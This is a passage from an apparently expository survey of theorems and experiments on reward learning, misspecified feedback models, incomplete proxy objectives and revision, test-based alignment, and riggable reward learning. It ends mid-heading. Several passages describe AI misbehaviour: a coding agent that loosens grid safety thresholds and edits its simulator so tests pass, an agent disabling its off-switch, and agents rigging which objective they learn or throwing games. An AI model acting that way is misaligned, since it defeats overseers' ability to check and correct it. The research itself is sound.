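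The pessimistic theorem covers any problem with continuous actions. For any feedback model, finite set of data and tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest possible. This holds even though the data consist of the actions this person is most likely to take.

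In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter θ near 1 makes high numbers attractive, and a θ near 0 makes low ones attractive. The modeller sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. It is actually close to 0, but this person greatly overrates a tiny range of numbers around 1. She almost never picks a number in that range, so her overall behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions. To prove the theorem, Hong and colleagues had to place the overrated range exactly where the data fell, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

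Their optimistic theorem rules out quirks like this one with two assumptions. Exactly one set of reward parameters must fit the data best, and the probabilities of actions must be "strongly log-concave" in those parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence of the model

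where c measures how strongly the second assumption holds, and the divergence is an average over the situations people actually reach. Because the left side is a square, a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the guaranteed error.

Log-concavity can fail in quite ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. The guarantee can also be very loose. For a person who discounts the future at a different rate than the modeller assumes, they bound the divergence by

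2 · |A| · Rmax · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to about 167, which guarantees very little.

Hong and colleagues' tests went better than the bound would suggest. In simulated grid worlds, they gave the person a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence in her control over her movements, and the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the model. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As Hong and colleagues moved the feedback model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the estimate of the landing pad's location steadily improved. In each of these tests, the modeller had only one unknown number to learn.

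### Which mistakes are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the feedback model are harmless. They assumed that the modeller has unlimited data, so it knows exactly how the person behaves, and that it finds a reward function that explains this behaviour under its feedback model. An error is harmless if that reward function always ranks strategies in the same order as the person's true reward function.

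By this standard, a wrong β is the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates. If the person's true β is half the assumed one, the modeller learns a reward function with every number halved, which leaves the ranking unchanged. This is consistent with the earlier finding that overestimating β is particularly harmful, because the modeller can halve every reward only if the hypothesis space contains the halved version, and the chess coach has just two hypotheses with fixed numbers. The coach also has to act after a few comparisons rather than with unlimited data.

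The Boltzmann model is robust to more kinds of error if the designer requires only that the learned reward have the same best strategy as the true reward. It then works for anyone who picks the best action more often than any other, however their mistakes are distributed. A model that assumes people always act optimally is not robust to any errors, even by this weaker standard.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even tiny errors of either kind can make the inferred reward function very wrong. It measured the error with a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all strategies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the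 true one, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to fall within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward function.

The reason involves potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole sequence of moves, discounted by the same γ, the bonuses cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state. They do not change which strategy is best, so a modeller cannot tell from behaviour whether they are there. If the bonuses use a factor of 0.99 but the true discount factor is 0.98, they no longer cancel, and each visit to a state adds 0.01 · Φ(s), discounted like any other reward. When Φ(s) is 1,000, for example, each visit is worth 10 extra points. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference between the discount factors can change which strategy is best.

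Skalse and Abate also proved that no feedback model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a good result when the observed behaviour is slightly off. In the Boltzmann model, a teacher with a very weak preference for instruction might choose it 50.1% of the time, and one with the opposite preference 49.9% of the time, so a small error in the data or the model is enough to mistake one for the other. This mistake can matter even when the preference looks weak. The teacher's reliability, β, and the size of the reward enter the formula only as a product, so a teacher who chooses instruction 50.1% of the time may care a great deal about it but choose very unreliably.

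Hong and colleagues' bound limits the effect of a small error in the discount factor, while the later theorem shows that the effect can be enormous. Both results can hold because their assumptions differ. Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, which rules out the shaping bonuses. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by squared distance. By that measure, a reward function with very small values is close to its own negative, even though the two rank strategies in opposite orders. A function and its hundredfold multiple are far apart but rank strategies identically.

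Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible reward functions may remove the troublesome pairs. For instance, if the designer knows that only one transition between states carries reward, a wrong discount factor may do no harm. But a restriction helps only if the intended objective remains in the set. Narrowing the set therefore risks the failure that Berk described, though a broad set makes the result more sensitive to errors in the feedback model.

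### When the modeller is wrong about the options

Jeon and colleagues warned that a modeller may not know what options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied how much harm this does. In their first example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

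In one experiment, simulated people showed a robot a route across a grid containing lava. Each person chose the best route available to her, but the robot interpreted her choice as if she had chosen from a different set of routes. The experiment covered 24 cases of each type of error. Regret here means the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

| Routes the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean regret |
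|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All her real options and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All her real options and some others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of her real options and some others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every type, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In these cases the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad one, but it is the worst of all the routes the robot thinks she could have picked, so the robot updates directly away from the truth. In one example it concluded that a person who wanted a short route with little lava wanted a long route with as much lava as possible.

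The same thing can happen to the chess coach. Suppose the teacher's screen shows two dull quick wins, and she marks one as slightly better. Because of a display fault, the coach thinks she chose that game over an instructive one. With the rewards and the β of 1 used earlier, the coach divides the odds for instruction by 7.4. Three such choices divide them by about 400, although none of the choices was evidence against instruction.

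Freedman and colleagues also proved that errors about the person's options cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from the real set and the assumed one, and if the reverse error, with the two sets swapped, is equally likely. The harm from one error then equals the benefit from its reverse. Real errors are unlikely to be so balanced, since people overlook options more often than they have options that a careful modeller has missed. Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the disastrous type of error less likely but still carries risk, as the peanut example shows.

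### Biased answers in part of the world

A teacher may also be reliable in most situations and biased in a few. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a working paper on RLHF, analyses such a case using two possible worlds whose reward functions differ only on a fraction α of contexts. In those contexts, people's answers lean one way or the other by ε. In all other contexts, the answers are coin flips. The learner does not know which world it is in, and if it follows the best strategy for the wrong one, it loses g in reward on average.

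The main theorem says that after n queries, even the best possible learner has an expected loss, in the worse of the two worlds, of at least

(g/4) · exp(−n · α · κ), where κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε)

The proof bounds the KL divergence between the records the two worlds would produce. Only queries in the special contexts provide evidence, the learner meets at most nα of these on average, and each adds at most κ, so the divergence is at most nακ. A standard inequality then converts this bound into a minimum probability that the learner picks the wrong world.

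The bound does not support the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", because it shrinks exponentially with the number of queries. Suppose the special contexts are the 5% of chess positions that are endgames, and the teacher's answers there split 60 to 40. The bound is a quarter of g with no queries, 17% of g after 100, and 0.4% after 1,000. The theorem therefore gives a minimum amount of data needed to close the gap, and is compatible with the gap closing completely. It also applies to every learner, including one that knows exactly how the teacher is biased in each world, and so has no misspecification, only too little data. The theorem gives no more specific result for a learner with a wrong feedback model, which could remain wrong for ever.

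In a second theorem, an oracle tells the learner which contexts are special, so the learner asks only about those and takes a majority vote. In the endgame example, it needs about 230 answers to reduce the expected loss to 1% of g. Only one position in twenty is an endgame, so it has to go through about 4,600 positions to find that many endgames. Without the oracle, the learner would have to ask about all 4,600 to get the same 230 useful answers, and would still not know which ones they were. The oracle reduces the number of questions the teacher must answer, but not the number of positions the learner must see.

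A more basic problem is that Gaikwad's definition of the feedback makes each answer equally likely in both worlds. In the special contexts, answers favour the better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other, but which action is better also changes between the worlds. If A is better in the first world, answers there favour A with probability ½ + ε. In the second world B is better and answers favour B with probability ½ − ε, so they again favour A with probability ½ + ε. This matches Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, in which opposite wants and opposite biases produce the same behaviour.

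Under this definition the gap would indeed last forever. But the oracle theorem would then be false, because knowing where answers are biased would not reveal the direction of the bias. Gaikwad's calculations instead assume that the answers differ between the worlds, in which case enough data can close the gap. The paper describes simulations to illustrate the theory but reports no results from them.

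### When the designer is wrong about the world

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a designer who has mixed up two switches. One takes the agent to the safe final state she wants, and the other takes it to an unsafe one.

In their framework, a reward function scores actions taken in particular states. The agent cannot act once it reaches a final state, so any reward function amounts to a preference for one switch over the other. The designer will accept only a function that favours the switch she believes is safe, and an agent that maximises it will end up in the unsafe state. She would reject any function that sends the agent to the safe state, because it favours the other switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this example to prove that there may be no reward function that is both correct and acceptable to the designer.

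The proof depends on attaching rewards to the switches. If the designer could reward the safe state itself, she would be happy with the reward function, and an agent that knew how the switches worked would press the right one. But the problem returns when the agent learns from her reactions. She would see the agent reach for the switch she wrongly believes is unsafe, and overrule it. A reward modeller that assumes she understands the switches would then infer that she wants the unsafe state. None of the standard feedback models allows for a designer who is wrong about what actions lead to.

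Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the agent should learn the designer's expectations instead of a single true reward function. They represent these expectations as limits on how often the agent should visit certain states, such as never entering an unsafe state. These expectations remain valid even when the designer's beliefs about the world are wrong. Their method infers which expectations may have led her to state her reward function, and asks her questions to narrow them down.

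To do this, the agent needs some idea of what the designer believes, and beliefs raise the same difficulty as biases. A person who presses the unsafe switch may be confused about the switches or may want the unsafe state, and the press alone does not show which. Unlike wants, beliefs about the world can be tested directly. For example, a few months of the pupil's results would test the chess teacher's belief in opening traps.

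## Proofs about a designer who keeps revising an incomplete objective

A teacher who sees the coach going wrong can also rewrite its objective herself instead of waiting for a reward modeller to infer what she wants. Her new version will be incomplete too, but she can replace it again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this succeeds. In their model, the designer watches what the planner does and decides which incomplete objective to give it next, while the planner learns nothing about her.

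The model describes the world by L numerical attributes, and the designer's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer's proxy objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the planner changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

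Their example is a website that ranks posts. The company cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and its utility is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' attention and the space on the page. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero. The best state is 5 for each attribute, with a utility of 20. The site starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with a utility of 16 and some resources to spare, since the squares add up to only 80.

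Revenue is easy to measure and well-being very hard, so the company tells the planner to maximise the sum of the first two attributes. If the planner raises those two evenly, and cuts the other two evenly once the spare resources run out, the site goes through these states:

| Stage | State | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
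| Best state | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back to its starting level | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| End | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy reaches 99% of its maximum before the company is worse off than at the start. The last 1% lowers the company's utility by another 1.9 points.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if a proxy leaves out any attribute, the planner can settle only where every omitted attribute is at its floor, whatever route it takes. If one were still above its floor, the planner could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase the proxy.

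### When the loss has no limit

In the example, the company's losses are limited because nothing falls below zero. The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which a fixed, incomplete proxy can cause arbitrarily large losses.

The first condition is that, for every utility level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and give the designer at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, if the planner pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor. When the first condition holds, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, there is a floor at which the planner is certain to leave the designer with utility of u or less. When it fails, a planner could maximise some incomplete proxy while the designer's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

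The proof of the harmful direction starts with the states whose utility is at least u. By compactness, one of these has the highest proxy score. From that state, the planner can lower an unmentioned attribute a little and raise a mentioned one, provided that the unmentioned attribute is above its floor. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with utility of at least u, so a planner that maximises the proxy must end up with utility below u.

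A two-attribute example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows the role of the floor. Utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has 3.32 of each. A planner that maximises happiness alone drives beauty down to its floor. With a floor of 0, it reaches x = 4.25, for a utility of 4.25. Lowering the floor to −10 adds only 0.07 units of happiness but removes ten units of beauty, so x = 4.32 and utility is −5.7. With a floor of −100, utility falls to about −96. This cannot happen in the website example, because squaring makes a negative attribute use up resources just as a positive one does. The sum of squares fits the theorem's assumptions only above zero.

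Neth's first objection to the theorem is that the floor may be high enough to protect the designer. Using the proxy would raise the utility of a website that started at (3, 3, 3, 3) from 12 to 14.1, although 20 was possible. The second is that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Squashing the utility function in the happiness example into the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change how it ranks any two states, so the planner does the same damage, but the theorem no longer applies.

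Both objections seem right to me, and they suggest a simpler test for a fixed proxy. If, in each of the designer's best states, some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum, a planner with that proxy cannot settle in any of those states.

### Revising at regular intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the designer step in at regular intervals. Each time, she looks at the state of the world and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the planner off. How much this helps depends on what the planner is allowed to do between interventions.

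If the designer knows only that the planner will raise the proxy, her safest choice is to switch it off immediately. The planner might raise ad revenue slightly while wiping out diversity and well-being, which would lower the website's value from 16 to about 4 before she first checked it. Checking more often does not help, because this version of the model does not limit the planner's speed.

Matters improve if the planner is efficient, meaning that it cuts an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for the proxy. The designer should then choose attributes by their sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on them:

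sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

On the website this equals 1/(2sᵢ), so at the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being. If the proxy consists of the J most sensitive attributes, an efficient planner moves resources from where they add little to where they add more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient change that raises such a proxy also raises true utility. If the planner's speed is also limited, the designer can check often enough that the state stays within that neighbourhood between checks.

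The company was therefore right to use revenue and engagement as the website's proxy at the start, but wrong to keep using it. The guarantee no longer holds when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are tied. If the planner takes resources evenly from diversity and well-being, they tie at (5, 5, 5, 5), which is the best state. If it takes resources only from diversity, they tie at (4.62, 4.62, 4.62, 6), with a utility of 19.86, and the designer has to stop there. The safe neighbourhood also shrinks as a tie approaches, so she must check more often or slow the planner down.

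The other remedy is a planner that leaves unchanged every attribute the proxy doesn't mention. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility, as long as the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly given the current levels of the rest. With revenue and engagement as its proxy, such a planner would take the website from 16 to 19.5 and stop.

Combining this restraint with revision gives the strongest result. At each interval, the designer names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the planner trades one against the other while leaving the rest alone. On the website, this reaches the best state in four rounds:

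| Round | Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revenue, diversity | (5.48, 2, 5.48, 6) | 18.95 |
| 2 | Engagement, well-being | (5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement | (5, 5, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the procedure always converges to an optimum. Utility never falls, so it must level off, which can happen only when all sensitivities are equal and no resources are left over. Such a state is optimal if U is concave and C is convex, as they assume. Roughly, this means that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more resources than the last.

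Each guarantee asks something different of the designer:

| How the planner behaves | What she must know | What she must do | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the proxy by any means | Nothing | Switch it off at once | No gain and no loss |
| Efficient, with a speed limit | Which attributes are most sensitive now, how she trades them off, and how far the planner can safely go | Revise before it goes too far, and stop at a tie | A gain in every interval, perhaps short of the best state |
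| Leaves unmentioned attributes alone | How she trades off the mentioned attributes at current levels of the rest | Set the proxy once | The best state possible with the rest unchanged |
| Leaves unmentioned attributes alone between revisions | Which attributes are most and least sensitive now, and how she trades them off | Keep revising | Convergence to the best state |

### What the designer has to see

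With revision, the designer doesn't have to write down her whole utility function and only needs to know how she values things near the current state. But to find the most and least sensitive attributes, she has to compare all of them, including the ones she left out. The second and fourth rounds on the website add well-being to the proxy, which the company had omitted because it was so hard to measure. The model limits how many attributes a proxy can include at once, but not which ones. A company that could never measure diversity or well-being would be stuck at 19.5 even with the most restrained planner.

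The designer also has to get the trade-offs right. Suppose the company names all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. The planner ends at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99), with a utility of 12.8, which is worse than leaving two attributes out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. For any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and still leads the planner to that state. On the website, the worst such state puts everything into one attribute, for a utility of 10. The paper shows only that such proxies exist, not how likely a designer is to end up with one.

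A designer who judges each revision by a limited test may approve a long series of revisions that make the results worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for programs that replace themselves with new versions. The test counts how many tasks a program solves within a time limit, and the true score counts how many it solves with no limit. Over k updates, the test score can rise at every step, from 0 to k, while the true score falls from 2k to k. The paper recommends periodically running a new test with a longer time limit. Automated revision has had a similar problem in practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, and that some simulated robots scored well by flailing instead of walking.

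The planner could help the designer find what she has missed. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a robot proposes new environments in which the current reward function might fail, so that the designer can revise the function before the robot has to act there.

Leaving unmentioned attributes alone is also hard, because nobody can give the planner a list of them. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) instead gave the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalised each action by how much it changed the agent's ability to score well on them, compared with doing nothing. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can no longer pursue any goal that involves the vase. They tested this in small grid worlds, including one where the agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out. The extra reward functions could be random, and as few as five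 were enough. But in another test, the simplest version of the agent still disabled its own off-switch. This matters because none of the results on revision hold if the planner can stop the designer from revising.

### How much information a fixed objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a bleaker conclusion about fixed objectives by counting bits of information instead of attributes. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. The designer must fix the objective before the planner learns about its environment. The planner then learns everything it needs and maximises the objective perfectly.

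Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no information, as when a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and does no harm. The second is the value that results when a very capable planner pursues an arbitrary goal and rearranges the world to suit it. They assume the second is much lower, and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the two.

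To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

(1/p) · KL(v, q)

Here v is the threshold, and q is roughly the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, with an allowance for how much that value varies. KL(v, q) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and q. A capable planner has some chance of bringing about each outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the largest of these chances. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be available. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being available, she needs a contingency plan with about a million entries.

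Marklund and colleagues also work through a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe result. The divergence is then about 4 bits, so she needs to supply at least 4 million bits of data, or half a megabyte. Designers routinely supply more than that.

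The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer. The bound depends on how much information it takes to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far less than it takes to describe one fully. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of entries.

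The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In the website example, however, one short formula gives the utility of every state. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value, and argue that the requirement could remain just as large. They leave other ways of generalising to future work. Whether their result applies to real objectives therefore depends heavily on how much structure human preferences have.

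### Limiting the planner, or revising the objective

One response to the danger of a capable planner is to make it less capable. Marklund and colleagues model this with a planner that maximises λ times the proxy minus a penalty for departing from harmless, uninformed behaviour. A small λ keeps it close to that behaviour. They prove that however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ do better than uninformed behaviour, provided that among the uninformed policies that look equally good, some can turn out better than others. Similarly, in the website example, a planner that stopped when the proxy reached 10 would have delivered the best possible state. But the theorem shows only that a suitable limit exists. To find it, the designer would have to see where true utility starts to fall, and she could then also revise the objective.

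Marklund and colleagues' lower bound does not cover a designer who revises the objective. They expect a planner to do better if it receives feedback from the designer as it acts, asks her about outcomes it is unsure of, or learns from the environment about what she wants. They leave open when this would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

The simplified case suggests that the designer could provide much less information if the planner asked questions. Suppose the planner first learns which outcomes it can bring about, then describes them to the designer one by one and asks whether each is safe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 700 yes-or-no answers give an even chance of finding a safe one. Without questions, the designer needed 4 million bits because she had to prepare for outcomes that would never be available.

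This works only if she can judge an outcome before it happens. If she recognises an unsafe outcome only after the planner has produced it, 999 of every 1,000 first attempts will be unsafe. Turner and colleagues point out that correcting the reward function is futile once the damage is irreversible. Asking also fails if safe outcomes are so rare that the planner would never find one to ask about.

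The designer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model avoids both problems because she never has to choose from all possible outcomes. She starts from a state she finds acceptable and lets the planner move a short distance at a time. I think revision escapes the bound only where changes to the world are reversible and slow enough for her to notice a loss while it is small.

Some losses stay hidden until they are large. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward is based on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who reviewed these figures every month would see steady improvement until a major blackout. She could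 forbid this trick once she knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

### Testing a system on requirements it has not seen

One way to look for hidden losses is to test the system against standards not used in its training. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) develops a theory of such tests called Aligned-PAC learning. The name comes from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of when success on sampled examples carries over to new ones.

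They replace the single objective with many requirements, each consisting of a way of scoring errors, a range of situations and a maximum acceptable error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in rare, hazardous situations. Under a single average score, a car could make up for hitting obstacles by imitating routine driving more closely. With separate requirements, it gets no credit for improving on one it already meets.

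The designer trains the system on some requirements and then tests it on others, drawn at random from the same collection. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score a violation by squaring the amount by which the average error exceeds its limit, with errors and limits on a scale from 0 to 1. The "mis-alignment gap" is the average score on the whole collection minus the average score on the training requirements. Their simple estimator tests N fresh requirements and N random draws from the training requirements, using k new examples for each, where

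N = 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, the designer needs 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. The test uses 70,120 examples in total, including those for the training requirements.

Because of the squaring, a system that met every training requirement but exceeded every other limit by 0.3 would have a gap of only about 0.09, so an estimate with an error of 0.1 could still come out at zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give an estimator that needs fewer examples in total, but they prove that in the worst case every estimator needs at least on the order of 1/ε² fresh requirements.

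A pass-or-fail test requires much less testing. The designer draws 60 fresh requirements, tests the system on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes all 60. A system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on more than 10% of requirements has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, a good system that only just meets its requirements may fail by chance.

These guarantees apply to a system that the designer fixed before the test. If she revises it in response to the results, she needs fresh requirements for the next version. Even then, if she keeps testing bad versions until one passes, one will eventually pass by chance. If she tests 20 bad versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, she can lower δ to 0.25% for each test, which raises the number of requirements from 60 to 120. Testing every revision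 is therefore practical if she has enough new requirements.

Every guarantee is relative to the collection from which the requirements come, so that supply is the weak point. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call it an open problem how to build a collection that represents what the designer intends. Near-duplicate requirements add little, and a topic counts in proportion to its share of the collection. If 1% of the website's requirements concern the well-being of its community, a random draw of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements and search for missing ones, but it might overlook the same things as the system it is testing. If no requirement in the collection mentions well-being, a planner that drives well-being to zero can pass all 3,506.

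## When the planner can steer what is learned

A designer who tests or revises an objective needs to judge it independently of the planner, but a planner that is still learning its objective may have a reason to influence her judgement. One example is a chess engine that works as a coach and learns its objective from a teacher. Winning quickly is easier for it than making a game instructive, so if it scores its plans by whichever objective it ends up with, it does better when the teacher asks for quick wins. If she is more likely to ask for them when she is tired, the coach's best plan is to question her late in the evening.

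A Bayesian modeller with a correct feedback model would not gain from this. It would give less weight to answers from a tired person, because they lean towards quick wins. Whatever it asked, its possible future estimates, weighted by their probability, would average out to its present one. A planner can gain from steering when the rule for turning answers into an objective lacks this property.

### Asking a parent about a career

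*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. Its main example is a child who may become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, who gives a definite answer, and adopts that answer as its reward function. The banker function is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor function.

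Suppose the parents always agree, but the child does not know which career they favour. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that the child cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable. Each possible environment μ has its own probabilities for the reward functions R, and the agent only has to work out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σμ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

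The agent's actions affect the history h that it sees, but they have no effect on P(R | μ).

If the child instead knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. The learning process is then riggable, meaning the agent's strategy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. A process is unriggable if the learned reward function, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same for every strategy.

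A process can be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. Suppose all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the child cannot change the average. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no fact about the world determines the right career, because it depends on whom the child asks.

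Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also proved a partial converse: for any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, and therefore the same best strategy. Constructing it can require enlarging the set of possible environments and allowing some odd reward functions. In the example with four equally likely combinations, the world where both parents say "banker" gets 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function. Each world where the parents disagree gets half the banker function plus half the doctor function. Once the mother has said "banker", the reward functions of the two remaining worlds average to the banker function.

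Armstrong and colleagues also proved that an agent that plans optimally under an unriggable process never chooses a strategy that is certain to do worse than some alternative under every reward function it might learn. Under a riggable process, it may choose such a strategy. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and asking the mother loses it 1 point under either function. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored one point more under both the banker function and the doctor function. They proved that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions leads to a sacrifice of this kind.

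An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays White and is rewarded if White wins, or plays Black and is rewarded if Black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance of being rewarded for a White win is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses on purpose.

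The partial converse implies that throwing the game is also the best strategy under some uninfluenceable process. Such a process prevents the planner from changing the objective, but that objective may still be wrong.

### What the agents learned to do

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents by trial and error on a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts next to some money, worth 10 under the banker function, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor function. The father is one square away and the mother is two. Each turn carries a penalty of 0.1. A standard agent adopts the first answer it hears, and if it asks nobody, it gives each function a weight of one half. A "counterfactual" agent takes the correct function to be whatever the mother would say if asked. The true scores below use the same definition.

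| What the agent knows at the start | What the standard agent does | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
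| The parents agree, but on an unknown career | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can already predict with certainty what the mother will say. But its learning rule gives full weight to the banker function only after she answers, so the agent takes four extra turns to ask a pointless question.

In the second case, asking a question would commit the agent to the doctor function, which gives it very little reward. If it asks nobody, it keeps half its weight on the banker function and counts its reward as half of 10, minus 0.1 for the turn. The correct function is the doctor function, under which the money is worth nothing.

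When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. This saves two turns, but half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then collects the wrong object and scores −0.3.

The counterfactual agent's advantage in the third case depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's word had counted instead, the standard agent would have been right to ask him. The pointless question would still be pointless with the father as the authority, because going straight to the money saves four turns under either reward function.

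### Asking what the designer would have said

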